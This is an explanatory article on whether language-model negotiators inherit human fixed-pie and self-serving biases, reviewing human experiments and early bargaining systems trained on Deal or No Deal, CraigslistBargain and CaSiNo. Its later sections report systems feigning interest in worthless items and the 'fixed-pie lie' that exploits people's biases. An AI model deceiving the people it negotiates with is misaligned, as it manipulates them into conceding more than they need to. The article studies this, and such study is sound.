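# Do language model negotiators inherit human fixed-pie and self-serving biases?

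## The two biases in human negotiators

The fixed-pie bias and the self-serving bias are two of the best-documented errors that people regularly make when they negotiate. The fixed-pie bias is the false belief that the other side's priorities mirror one's own, so that every gain for one side is a loss for the other. It tends to produce worse deals than the parties could have had. The self-serving bias is the tendency to judge whatever favours one's own side as fair or as likely to happen, and it tends to prevent the parties from reaching a deal.

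Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to write from very large collections of human text, including text in which people haggle, argue over contracts and give each other advice on negotiating. Developers have begun to use these models to build agents that bargain on somebody's behalf. An agent with the fixed-pie bias would miss gains available to both sides, and one with the self-serving bias might advise its user to turn down a good settlement. Research on people shows what to look for in models, but it is hard to establish whether they have inherited either bias because the same bad deal can have several causes.

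### One job offer, three issues

Distributive negotiation is bargaining over one divisible thing, usually a price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, gives the example of haggling over jewellery in a bazaar, and argues that only a small percentage of negotiations are like this. Most business deals also involve delivery, financing, timing and service, and the two sides seldom care about all of these equally. Integrative negotiation is bargaining over several issues that the sides value differently, so some deals are better than others for both sides.

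Suppose a candidate and a recruiter have to agree on a salary, a start date and an office. Each of them has a private table of points, which stands for how much the possible terms are worth to them. For salary and start date the tables look like this:

| Issue | Whose points | Candidate's worst term | | Midpoint | | Candidate's best term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | Candidate | 0 | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
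| Salary | Recruiter | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Start date | Candidate | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| Start date | Recruiter | 100 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 0 |

By contrast, both negotiators want the same office, which is worth 20 points to each. A compromise office is worth 10 points to each, and the office neither likes is worth nothing.

If the candidate and the recruiter meet in the middle on every issue, the candidate gets 50 + 20 + 10 = 80 points and the recruiter gets 20 + 50 + 10 = 80. Both can do better, because salary matters far more to the candidate and the start date matters far more to the recruiter. If the recruiter pays the top salary and the candidate starts on the recruiter's preferred day, each loses 20 points on one issue and gains 50 on the other. This exchange is called logrolling, which means giving way on an issue one values little in return for an issue one values more. If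 they also choose the office they both want, each ends up with 120 points.

| Deal | Candidate | Recruiter | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split all three issues | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Split salary and date, take the shared office | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Trade salary for date, compromise on the office | 110 | 110 | 220 |
| Trade salary for date, take the shared office | 120 | 120 | 240 |

The last deal is Pareto-efficient, which means that neither side can do better without the other doing worse. Lowering the salary by one step gives the candidate 95 points and the recruiter 130, and that deal is also Pareto-efficient. Efficiency is separate from fairness, so two negotiators who have found all the value can still disagree over how to divide it.

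Both can also walk away. A party's reservation value is the worst deal it would still accept, set by what it gets if talks fail. If the candidate has a rival offer worth 60 points to her, and the recruiter has a second-choice applicant worth 60 to him, neither will sign for less than 60. The joint surplus is the sum of what both gain over walking away. It is 160 − 120 = 40 points for the deal that splits everything and 240 − 120 = 120 for the best deal. So the split deal captures two thirds of the available points but only one third of the available surplus. Researchers sometimes report one figure and sometimes the other, and the two can give very different impressions of the same bargaining.

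### The fixed-pie bias

In real life the candidate sees only her own table and has to guess the recruiter's. If she has the fixed-pie bias, she assumes his table is the reverse of hers, so that the lowest salary is worth 100 points to him, his favourite start date is worth only 40, and he wants a different office. Every possible deal then seems to add up to 160 points, and the even split looks like a fair division of everything available. The deal that would really give them 120 each looks to her like 120 for herself and 40 for him, so she expects him to refuse it. A recruiter with the same bias sees the same deal as lopsided in his own favour, so neither has much reason to suggest it.

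The psychologists Leigh Thompson and Reid Hastie (1990) measured this guess in *Social perception in negotiation* by asking negotiators to estimate the other side's payoffs. The candidate, for example, would fill in a blank copy of the recruiter's table. An experimenter can then compare her answers with the true table and with her own table reversed. If she writes that the lowest salary is worth 100 to the recruiter, she has reversed her own payoffs. The correct answer is 40, and 70 is halfway between the two.

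In two studies, most negotiators entered the talks expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many then learned that this was wrong, usually within the first few minutes. Those who learned early earned more than those who learned late.

The numbers were not the only evidence. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, also used rating scales and the comments of negotiators who thought aloud as they bargained, and these pointed the same way. They report there that the beliefs people held before the talks had no relation to the outcome, whereas the beliefs they held after about five minutes did predict it. A wrong first guess, then, is common and fairly harmless. What goes with poor deals is a wrong guess that survives the first exchange. (This is a correlation, and somebody who is quick to read the other side may well be a better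 bargainer in other respects too.)

The estimates need to go issue by issue because asking only for a total can miss the bias. If the candidate has the fixed-pie bias and is asked after the 80–80 deal how many points the recruiter got in total, she subtracts her own 80 from 160 and answers 80, which happens to be correct even though her belief about the individual issues is false.

The office in the example illustrates a different mistake. Thompson (1995), in *They saw a negotiation*, defines the incompatibility error as the belief that the other party's interests are completely opposed to one's own when they are completely compatible. On a single issue, this means failing to notice that both sides want the same thing. Negotiators who make this error are wrong about which outcome the other side prefers, rather than about how much it cares, as in the fixed-pie bias. A candidate could understand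 that the recruiter cares more about dates than about money and still assume that he wants to put her in a different office; in the example, that pair would end up with 110 each. Another candidate might discover that both sides want the same office but miss the trade, for 90 each. Thompson and Hastie found that the two errors appeared to be unrelated.

The incompatibility error is surprisingly common given how easy it is to fix. Bazerman describes an eight-issue simulation by Thompson in which both parties had identical preferences on two of the issues. Even so, 39% of pairs failed to agree on the option they both preferred for at least one of those two. Negotiators who did agree on it often believed they had beaten the other side on that issue, which would have led them to overestimate their own powers of persuasion.

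These biases seem to come partly from having a side in the negotiation. In the first of three experiments, Thompson had partisan and non-partisan observers watch a negotiation, and the non-partisan observers were more likely to detect compatible interests than the negotiators themselves. The later experiments tried to improve people's judgments by raising their involvement or holding them accountable for those judgments. This made non-partisans more accurate but partisans less accurate. More effort is therefore not enough to correct the biases, since partisans may use it to support their own side.

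Bottom and Paese (1997), in *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation*, attribute the fixed-pie belief to false consensus, people's habit of overestimating how widely others share their preferences. In their account, negotiators use their own preferences as a cue to the other side's, and this leads them to anticipate a fixed-sum conflict. The candidate cares most about salary, so she supposes that the recruiter does too. She also knows, correctly, that he would like to pay less, so she assumes that his payoff table is the reverse of hers.

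This account explains the error about priorities well but the error about the office poorly. If people simply projected their own wishes, the candidate would correctly assume that the recruiter likes the same office she does. Something else, perhaps the expectation that a negotiation is a contest, has to produce the incompatibility error. That would be one reason the two errors turn up in different people, although the abstracts of these papers do not report a test of this idea.

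The number of negotiators also matters. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Multiparty Negotiations and the Fixed Pie Perception*, Laurie Weingart, a researcher on the study it describes, explains that groups of more than two negotiators found effective agreements just as well as pairs did, because a multiparty setting "breaks the fixed pie assumption". Negotiators presumably find it harder to assume that several other people's interests are all directly opposed to their own.

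The fixed-pie belief can also affect how people judge an offer. Bazerman describes a study in which Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked Americans to judge an arms reduction proposal. Of those who heard that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56% thought it favoured the Soviet Union and 28% thought it favoured both sides equally. When others heard that the same proposal came from President Reagan, the figures were 27% and 45%. Bazerman reads this as fixed-pie thinking, in which whatever is good for the other side is bad for us. His reading is plausible, but a more charitable one is that somebody who knows little about missiles can reasonably infer that Gorbachev would propose terms that suited him. The error is to conclude from this that the terms hurt the United States.

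### The self-serving bias

Bazerman and Chugh's *Bounded Awareness* lists many other failings of negotiators, including anchoring, in which the first number mentioned influences the final agreement. The self-serving bias deserves separate treatment because it can wreck a negotiation even where there is nothing to trade and nothing to misunderstand about the other side's priorities.

Self-serving bias shows up in judgments of fairness even when no one is bargaining. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, retell an experiment by Messick and Sentis, who asked people to imagine that one worker had put in 7 hours for $25 and another had put in 10, and to say what the second worker should get. When people imagined that they had worked the ten hours themselves, their average answer was $35.24. When the other person had done so, it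 was $30.29. Paying both at the same hourly rate would give the ten-hour worker $35.71, and paying both the same sum would give $25. Both rules are defensible, and people leaned towards the one that suited them.

A bargaining experiment by Roth and Murnighan, which Thompson and Loewenstein also describe, shows the conflict of rules more plainly. Two people had to divide 100 lottery tickets. One stood to win $20 and the other $5. One natural solution is to split the tickets equally. The other is to give 80 tickets to the $5 player and 20 to the $20 player, so that each can expect to win $4 on average. The $20 players argued for equal tickets and the $5 players for equal expected winnings. Disagreement was more frequent when the $5 player knew both prizes, because this information gave the pair a second defensible rule to argue over.

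The best-known experiments on self-serving bias use a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a road accident. Loewenstein, Issacharoff and colleagues (1993) used condensed papers from the case in *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining*. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, later gave it to 468 law students in the role of counsel. They note that the file leaves much unresolved. No witness saw the collision itself, and the intersection had poor sight lines. The driver admitted to drinking earlier in the day, but the evidence conflicts on whether he was impaired. The claim for pain and suffering also looks high given the medical evidence.

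Experimenters in 1993 randomly assigned 80 undergraduates and 80 law students to be plaintiff or defendant and gave them all the same case file. Before bargaining, each subject guessed what the judge had awarded and named a fair settlement. Stark and Milyavsky report that the plaintiffs' guesses averaged $14,527 more than the defendants', and their fair settlements averaged $17,709 more. These gaps were roughly half the value of the case, which an expert in civil litigation, acting in place of a judge, had put at $30,560 after reading the file. The pairs who were furthest apart took longest to settle and were most likely to fail to reach a settlement.

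That still leaves room for doubt about cause, since stubborn people might both predict awards in their own favour and refuse to compromise. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, dealt with the problem by changing the order of events. Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, sets out the procedure step by step:

1. Some subjects learned their role first, then read the 27 pages, predicted the award and named a fair settlement. The others read, predicted and judged first, and learned their role only just before they negotiated.
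2. Everyone could earn a $1 bonus for a prediction within $5,000 of the award, so there was a small reward for being accurate.
3. The pair then had 30 minutes, divided into six rounds. In each round both submitted a bid at the same time. If the bids overlapped, the case settled at the midpoint.
4. If the bids did not overlap, each side paid $5,000 in legal fees and they tried again. After the sixth round the judge's award took effect.

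By the time they bargained, all the subjects knew their role and had read the same file. They differed only in whether they had learned their role before or after reading. If those who learned it before reading reached agreement less often, that would mean their role had biased how they read the file.

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues found more failures to settle when participants learned their roles first. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and also saw fewer settlements in that condition. But their effect was substantially smaller, and their Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They attribute this result to the smaller effect in a tightly controlled laboratory, and they regard the replication as successful. The size of the effect may still be open, so comparisons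 of language models with "the human bias" should specify which human estimate they use.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) found a larger contrast in a further experiment with the same case, using 49 pairs of MBA students. In the 39 pairs that settled, the plaintiff's prediction exceeded the defendant's by an average of $6,562. In the 10 pairs that failed to settle, the average gap was $41,800. The experimenters had asked about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating. Those pairs' predictions were $4,676 apart on average, against $21,783 for the rest, and 4% of them failed to settle, against 35%. Because the experimenters assigned the exercise at random, this is better evidence of cause than the gap alone, though with 49 pairs the percentages rest on few failures.

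### When predictions block a deal

There is a simple piece of arithmetic behind these results. Say the plaintiff predicts an award of P and the defendant predicts an award of D, and going to trial would cost them *a* and *b* respectively. The plaintiff expects to come away from trial with P − *a*, so that is her reservation value and she will accept nothing less. The defendant expects to lose D + *b* and will pay nothing more. A settlement that suits both can exist only if P − *a* is no greater than D + *b*. Rearranged, this is the settlement condition:

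P − D ≤ *a* + *b*

In words, a deal is possible only if the plaintiff's predicted award minus the defendant's is at most their combined trial costs.

If the plaintiff predicts an award of $58,000, the defendant predicts $42,000, and a trial would cost each of them $5,000, the plaintiff will accept no less than $53,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $47,000. Their predictions differ by $16,000, which is more than their combined costs of $10,000, so they can't agree on a settlement and spend that $10,000 going to court. Had both predicted $50,000, any settlement between $45,000 and $55,000 would have left each of them better off by their own estimate. They can still settle without being perfectly objective. With predictions of $54,000 and $46,000, the gap is only $8,000, and they could settle for anything between $49,000 and $51,000.

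The idea that mutual optimism about a trial prevents settlement is old in the economics of law; *Does Overconfidence Lead to Bargaining Failures?* cites work on it by Priest and Klein from 1984. The self-serving bias makes each side err in its own favor. If the errors were random, plaintiffs would guess too low about as often as too high, and many of the errors would make settlement easier. In the 1997 experiment, the plaintiff predicted a higher award than the defendant did in the vast majority of pairs who had not listed the weaknesses in their cases. Among pairs who had, the differences between the two predictions were spread about evenly around zero.

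The condition does not fully explain why pairs in the mock case failed to settle. According to Autor, a pair that never settled paid $25,000 each in fees, so settling in the first round saved the pair $50,000. Settling in the second saved $40,000, and the saving kept falling by $10,000 a round. At the average gap of the failed pairs, $41,800, a deal was possible only in the first round. At the average gap of the pairs who had not listed weaknesses, $21,783, it was possible through the third. So even quite biased pairs typically had some room to settle at the start, and some of them did not use it in time. Part of the reason may be that people care about more than expected money and also turn down terms that strike them as unfair.

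### Fairness and strikes

Thompson and Loewenstein tested this with strikes, where there is no judge's award to predict. In their first experiment, 21 pairs of MBA students bargained over the wage at a small steel company, with one student as the union and the other as management. Both read the same five-page case description. They exchanged written wage offers without speaking, and each exchange counted as a day. After two days without agreement, a strike began that cost both sides more the longer it lasted.

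Before negotiating, each side wrote down what it thought a neutral third party would consider a fair wage. The union side's average was $10.61 and management's was $10.46. Strikes lasted 7.4 days on average. Pairs whose estimates were further apart tended to have longer strikes, by about two days for every additional fifteen cents, and this difference accounted for about a quarter of the variation in strike length. Under the rules of the exercise, fifteen cents on the wage were worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. A strike of average length cost the union about $640,000 and management about $1.56 million, roughly twice what the fifteen cents were worth to management.

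In the second experiment, 180 people bargained over teachers' pay, each representing either a union or a board of education. Both sides saw each other's payoffs and strike costs and took a short quiz to check that they understood them, so the fixed-pie bias could not explain a failure to agree. Even so, only four of the 90 pairs avoided a strike. Before bargaining, the two sides' ideas of a fair salary were $355 apart, on a scale from $24,000 to $26,000. Among pairs who gave their opinion before the talks, a bigger gap went with a longer strike (a correlation of 0.50). Among those who gave it afterwards, the gap was smaller, at $170, and had almost no relation to the length of the strike. This suggests that ideas of fairness shape the dispute, rather than being invented afterwards to justify it.

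Thompson and Loewenstein also varied how much the negotiators knew. Some pairs got a page of background on the dispute, with facts that helped each side, which a separate group of readers had judged to be neutral. Of the pairs without the page, 43% settled on the obvious midpoint of $25,000, compared with 22% of the pairs who had it. The page raised the salary teachers considered fair from about $25,120 to $25,270, but did not reliably change the board's figure. When later asked to recall the facts, negotiators remembered on average 4.2 that favoured their own side and 3.5 that favoured the other.

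The existence of self-serving bias is better established than its mechanism. In the strike experiment, people remembered more of the facts that favored their own side but did not rate those facts as more important. Loewenstein and colleagues, using the accident case, found both selective memory and selective weighting. Hippel and Hoeppner concluded that knowing one's role had its entire effect through the weighting of legal arguments. The disagreement matters in practice because a negotiator who has the full file open doesn't need to rely on memory, but can still give too much weight to the material that favors their own side.

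These participants are mostly students playing for small stakes or course grades. But *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which found the fairness bias among real negotiators and linked it to strikes. Autor points out in notes on the study that it was not an experiment and that what negotiators tell a researcher may be strategic.

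### What would count as inheritance in a model

Suppose two language models negotiate the job offer and settle at 80–80. The deal alone does not show that they have the fixed-pie bias, because three different failures can lead to the same deal.

The candidate's model may wrongly assume that the recruiter's priorities mirror its own, which is the human bias. It may instead correctly identify that the recruiter cares more about the start date but still propose to meet in the middle, because a compromise sounds polite or because nothing prompts it to use that information. Or it may try to make a good trade but add up the points wrongly. These errors need different remedies, since correct information about the recruiter helps only with the first.

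What human negotiators believe can also differ from what they offer and what they end up with. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and noted that people sometimes settle for a worse outcome even when they realise that their interests are compatible. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A Nasty but Effective Negotiation Strategy*, found that in 28% of negotiations people pretended to disagree on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing, to win a concession on another. From her messages alone, a candidate who objects to the office she secretly wants looks the same as one who has made the incompatibility error.

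Good deals can be just as ambiguous. Two negotiators will reach the trade without understanding each other's priorities if each holds firm on the issue worth 100 points to them and concedes the one worth 40.

A test for the fixed-pie bias needs to measure at least beliefs, offers and outcomes. To measure beliefs, the experimenter asks the model to fill in the other side's payoff table, issue by issue, and checks whether its errors lean towards its own table in reverse. Errors in all directions indicate ignorance rather than this bias. It makes sense to ask before the first message and again after a few, given what Thompson and Hastie found about the first five minutes. A model that starts by assuming the other side's table is the reverse of its own, but drops that assumption once the recruiter has mentioned the start date twice, is behaving like a fairly good human negotiator. For offers,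 the experimenter checks whether the model's proposals use its beliefs. For outcomes, the experimenter calculates the joint surplus and separately checks that the model can score a finished deal correctly.

A test for self-serving bias should use the design of the accident case, giving the model the same file and questions and changing only its role. If the model predicts a higher award as plaintiff than as defendant, the role has affected its judgment. A version with no role provides a neutral baseline. However, a model told to represent the plaintiff may name a high figure as advocacy, as a lawyer would in an opening letter, without expecting that award. Participants in the human experiments made their predictions before bargaining and were paid for accuracy, so a fair test of a model must make it equally clear that it should give an honest forecast.

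To say that a model inherits a bias from people is also to claim that the bias came from them. A model might split every issue because its training text is full of people who do so. It might equally do so because of preference tuning, in which developers train a model on judgments of which answers people prefer. This tends to make the model agreeable. Both causes could produce identical transcripts, so telling them apart requires comparing models before and after preference tuning, or changing the training text and seeing whether the bargaining changes.

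## What early systems learned from human bargaining dialogues

Between 2017 and 2021, researchers collected thousands of written negotiations between people and used them to train the first systems that bargained freely in English. These systems are tiny by today's standards, which makes the causes of their behaviour easier to trace. A modern language model learns from a large part of the internet, but the best-known early system learned only from negotiations over books, hats and balls. Training it to copy people made it give in too easily, and then training it to score points made it too stubborn. Either fault can lead to a poor deal even when the system has no false belief about what the other side wants.

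### Dividing books, hats and balls

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each pair exchanged typed messages to divide five to seven objects (books, hats and balls). Each worker saw only their own values for the objects, and the full set was always worth 10 points to each. Every object had value for at least one worker and some had value for both, so they could not both score 10. Once one worker marked the deal as done, both entered the division they thought they had agreed on. Both scored zero if their entries conflicted or if they gave up, which the rules allowed after ten turns.

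This produced 5,808 dialogues, averaging 6.6 turns and under eight words a turn. The pairs agreed in 80.1% of dialogues and scored 6.0 points on average. Of their deals, 76.9% were Pareto-efficient. In the rest, nearly a quarter, one person could have scored more without the other scoring less.

Some of those missed gains may be due to haste rather than the fixed-pie bias. The workers earned 15 cents a dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximal score. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) point out in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* that poor incentives can lead such workers to choose short, easy negotiations to save time.

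### From copying people to scoring points

Lewis and colleagues turned every dialogue into two training examples, one from each side's point of view. Each example listed the objects and their value to that side, followed by the conversation and the final division. One part of a small neural network learned to predict each next word of the conversation, and another part learned to predict the division. Because the network was never given the partner's values, it could learn only how people with certain values tend to talk and how their partners tend to reply.

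The second version used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system according to the rewards it earns. It trained through self-play, practising against a copy of itself. The copy stayed fixed because the language drifted away from English when both sides changed. After each of about 4,000 practice conversations, the training made the system's messages more probable if it had scored above its running average and less probable if it had scored below. After every four of these updates, the system was trained once on the human dialogues to keep its language recognisable.

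The researchers also had the system plan. At each turn it wrote ten candidate messages, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sent the one with the best average score. They tried planning with both the imitating network and the reward-trained one. The table shows each version's results, with the system's own score first.

| Version | Score against people | Deals reached | Deals that were Pareto-efficient | Score against the imitator | Deals reached | Deals that were Pareto-efficient |
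|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% | 66.2% | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 49.6% |
| Reward training | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% | 69.1% | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 58.6% |
| Planning | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% | 78.3% | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 63.7% |
| Reward training and planning | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% | 82.4% | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 74.8% |

The version with both improvements easily beat the imitator and almost always reached a deal with it, but more than four in ten of its negotiations with people ended without a deal. The deals it did reach with people averaged 15.1 points for the two sides combined, compared with 13.8 for the imitator's. When failed negotiations are counted as zero, its combined average falls to 8.8 points, below the imitator's 10.5.

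The high share of efficient deals is also less impressive than it looks, because any negotiator who insists on every object it values and leaves the rest will reach an efficient deal, whatever it believes about the other side. In one conversation, the system valued the only book at 6 points, the only hat at 4 and the three balls at nothing. It held out for the book and the hat, and the person took the balls. The system scored 10 points and the person scored 6. That deal was efficient because the system already had everything it valued, and the person could only have gained at its expense.

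### Why one version gave in and the other would not

The imitator was a softer bargainer than the workers it copied, and did worse against people than people did against one another. Lewis and colleagues point to the way it chose its words, because there are fewer ways to accept an offer than to make a new one. Suppose people turn down a certain offer 60% of the time, in twenty different wordings, and accept it 40% of the time, always by writing "deal". Most people refuse, but "deal" is by far the most likely single message, so a system that favours likely messages will accept too often.

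He, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*, saw the same weakness in a model they had trained to imitate human negotiators. When buying a fitness tracker listed at $60, the model offered $52, then accepted $60 as soon as the seller repeated the price and offered delivery. About 80% of the Deal or No Deal conversations end in agreement, and Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, argue that a system trained on them therefore tends to agree however bad the deal is.

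This soft imitator was also the partner that the reward-trained version practised against. Chawla and colleagues give an example with two books, one hat and three balls:

| | Each book | The hat | Each ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the reward-trained system | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Value to the imitator | 0 | 7 | 1 |

The reward-trained system asked for the balls and the hat, which gave it a score of 8. The imitator agreed, although this left it with two books that were worth nothing to it and a score of zero, no better than having no deal. If the reward-trained system had taken the balls and the books instead, it would still have scored 8, and the imitator would have scored 7 with the hat.

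The system had no reason in training to consider whether the hat might matter more to the other side, because only its own points counted and its partner accepted anyway. Its behavior therefore looks like that of a negotiator with the fixed-pie bias, who never considers this possibility.

People accepted less readily, and Lewis and colleagues found that they often walked away with nothing rather than yield to an opponent that kept rephrasing the same demand. When He and colleagues repeated the reward training without the regular returns to human dialogues, the system reached a deal with people only 33% of the time. Some of the repetition came from how the training changed the system's language. Yarats and Lewis (2017), in *Hierarchical Text Generation and Planning for Strategic Dialogue*, found that a system trained in the older way repeated a message in 12% of its dialogues, compared with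 1% when the reward training could change what the system chose to say but not how it worded it.

The best evidence that the practice partner caused the stubbornness comes from an experiment in which Chawla and colleagues trained a new system against a different partner, one that was already stubborn. Any practice conversation that reached 20 messages counted as a failure, with zero points for both sides. They then had about 100 people negotiate with each version. Talks failed 9.7% of the time with the new system and 19.8% with the standard one, and the average total for both sides rose from 10.3 points to 12.1. The new system was still trained only for its own score, but it had learned that refusing to compromise could lose it points.

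Kwon and colleagues changed the partner differently, retraining it during practice on better replies to unfamiliar moves. They also tested several systems with 101 people. Even a model trained to imitate the full set of human dialogues scored below its human partners, which they took as a sign that people bargain harder than the dataset implies. If so, the dataset is a poor guide to human bargaining, however well a system copies it.

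### Pretending to want the books

Lewis and colleagues also found many cases where their systems asked for something worthless to them and later gave it up as if making a concession. In one, two hats were worth 5 points each to the system, and the four books and one ball were worth nothing. It first asked for everything except the ball. When the person refused, it said it needed the hats and the person could have the rest. The person agreed and scored 6 points for the books and the ball, while the system scored 10.

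Feigning interest in an item makes sense as a deliberate tactic only if the other side's values differ from one's own. A negotiator with the fixed-pie bias who doesn't care about books assumes that the other side doesn't either. That negotiator would expect to gain nothing in return for giving the books up, and so would have no reason to pretend to want them. Feigned interest therefore appears to be evidence against the bias.

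This evidence is fairly weak, though, because a system that plans by simulation doesn't need to estimate who wants the books. If a large demand followed by a retreat scores well in its simulated conversations, it will make the large demand. The rules also ensured that every object had value for at least one side, so anything worthless to the system was certain to be worth something to the person. A system could learn this regularity without working out what a particular partner wanted most. The regularity wouldn't help with objects that both sides value to different degrees, which logrolling often depends on.

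Even in people, success with this kind of tactic does not imply insight. O'Connor and Carnevale found that negotiators' aspirations predicted their gains from the tactic better than the accuracy of their perceptions did. In *The Misrepresentation Game*, Gratch, Nazari and Johnson studied the related "fixed-pie lie", in which a negotiator falsely claims to want the same things as the other side. *These Machines Want to Make You a Deal*, from the USC Institute for Creative Technologies, explains that the lie works because people expect one side to win and the other to lose. They don't ask what their opponent would give up, and they concede more than they have to when the opponent keeps refusing. A system can therefore exploit people's fixed-pie bias whether or not it shares that bias.

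### Haggling over a price

CraigslistBargain, which He and colleagues published in 2018, contains 6,682 dialogues about the price of real items from the classified advertising site Craigslist, including furniture, cars and phones. Buyer and seller both saw the listed price, and the buyer also had a private target of 50%, 70% or 90% of it.

For training and testing, the researchers scored deals on price alone. The buyer gets 1 point at the target price, the seller gets 1 point at the listed price, and both get zero halfway between, so one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In one conversation about an old television, the listed price was $275, the buyer's target was $192, and they settled on $225 with delivery included. The buyer scores about 0.2 points and the seller about −0.2. Delivery doesn't affect the score, even though it may have saved the buyer much more trouble than it caused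 the seller.

On this scale there is no mutually beneficial trade to find, so the fixed-pie belief is correct. A system that imitates the dialogues could still learn to offer delivery, since the researchers encouraged such side offers, but training on the score would not reward it for doing so.

Imitation and reward training differed even more here than with the books and hats. People reached a deal with one another 91% of the time. Two systems trained to imitate people, one choosing words directly and the other choosing a type of move first, reached a deal with people 75% and 84% of the time. Versions of the same two designs trained to maximise their own score reached a deal only 31% and 22% of the time, though the deals they did reach met their goals in full.

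A system told to split the difference whenever it made a counter-offer did much better, reaching deals 75% of the time and still coming out slightly ahead on price. Splitting the difference is sensible when price is the only issue, but a system that did the same in the job offer would miss the trade.

### Campers who discuss their priorities

*CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) contains 1,030 dialogues designed to give negotiators more to talk about than offers. Participants played campsite neighbours dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. Each participant received a random ranking of the three items. A package of their first choice was worth 5 points, their second choice 4 and their third choice 3, while walking away was worth 5 points in total. Participants also prepared personal reasons for wanting each item, such as a planned hike or a medical need.

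The participants had also watched a training video with instructions to start with high offers and discuss preferences. This training makes the dialogues richer, but untrained people may ask about the other side's priorities less often than the dialogues suggest.

Three annotators labelled the 4,615 messages in 396 of the dialogues, and the researchers measured how people's behaviour correlated with the points they earned. A correlation of zero means no relationship, and asterisks mark statistically significant correlations.

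| What the camper did | Share of messages | Correlation with own points | Correlation with both sides' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said why they needed an item | 21% | 0.022 | −0.003 |
| Appealed to fairness | 10% | −0.084* | −0.140* |
| Said why others in their group needed an item | 9% | −0.045 | −0.176* |
| Asked about the partner's priorities | 8% | 0.055 | 0.053 |
| Said they did not need an item | 4% | −0.066 | −0.003 |

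Campers argued for their own needs about two and a half times as often as they asked about their partner's. Even after the training, dialogues averaged less than one question about priorities. But campers who asked more did not do reliably better, and neither did those who said more about their own needs.

Part of the explanation may be that the campers had little to gain from finding a better division. If two campers rank the items in the same order, every division gives them 36 points in total. If their rankings are opposite, the best division gives 42, only a sixth more. In the job offer, the best deal is worth 50% more than the even split. A camper with the fixed-pie bias would therefore lose few points, so a weak link between questions and points is not surprising.

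Pairs earned more in total when their rankings left more room for trade, with a correlation of 0.425. The researchers take this to mean that participants discovered the potential for joint gain. They may have, but the same correlation would appear if each participant held on to their own first choice.

The dialogues also contain moves that resemble feigned interest. In a sample conversation, one camper wants water most of all. The other, who ranks water last, replies that it is "a little important to us too" and suggests taking some extra food instead. Water was worth 3 points a package to her, so this was not quite a lie. Together, the two campers scored 41 of the 42 points available. A system trained on such conversations could learn to use a low-priority item as a bargaining chip by copying people, without any reward training.

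### The beliefs nobody recorded

It would be reasonable for a system trained only on CraigslistBargain to treat negotiation as a contest over a fixed amount. A system would learn something different from the other two collections, because the researchers assigned values at random. If the rankings in CaSiNo were independent, two campers would have the same ranking only about one time in six, so a system that learned to predict its partner's priorities would learn not to assume that they matched its own. But a system trained by imitation learns to predict what people say, even when they are wrong about each other. If the workers had the fixed-pie bias and it shaped their offers, the system would make the same offers.

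None of the three projects asked participants to estimate the other side's values, as Thompson and Hastie had done in 1990, so nobody can check whether the participants assumed a fixed pie. CaSiNo participants rated how satisfied they were and how much they liked their partner. When He and colleagues tested their finished systems, they asked people whether their partner had behaved like a reasonable human.

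Johnson, Roediger and colleagues (2019) found in *Assessing Common Errors Students Make When Negotiating* that students' results were closely tied to how well they understood their opponent's preferences. Some students failed to draw out the information they needed, and others got it but failed to use it. Counting questions, as in CaSiNo, cannot distinguish a camper who ignored the answer from one who built an offer around it, so negotiators' beliefs about the other side are also worth recording.

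Researchers can still measure how much a careful reader could have inferred from the messages. In *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022) trained systems to rank a camper's priorities from the conversation. The best system, built on the language model RoBERTa, got the whole ranking right 64% of the time after five of the camper's messages, compared with about 16% for random guessing. On a sample of 100 dialogues, a human expert got it right 75% of the time and the system 66%.

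The system was right about negotiators' priorities 69% of the time when there was least to gain from trading and 60% when there was most. The researchers had expected such a difference, because people who compete for the same items tend to state their demands more openly. Priorities were hardest to identify in the negotiations where knowing them would have helped most. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026) reports that a larger model, with 70 billion parameters, was well behind these older systems on the same task when working from a prompt alone.

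## Whether models know the other side's priorities and trade on them

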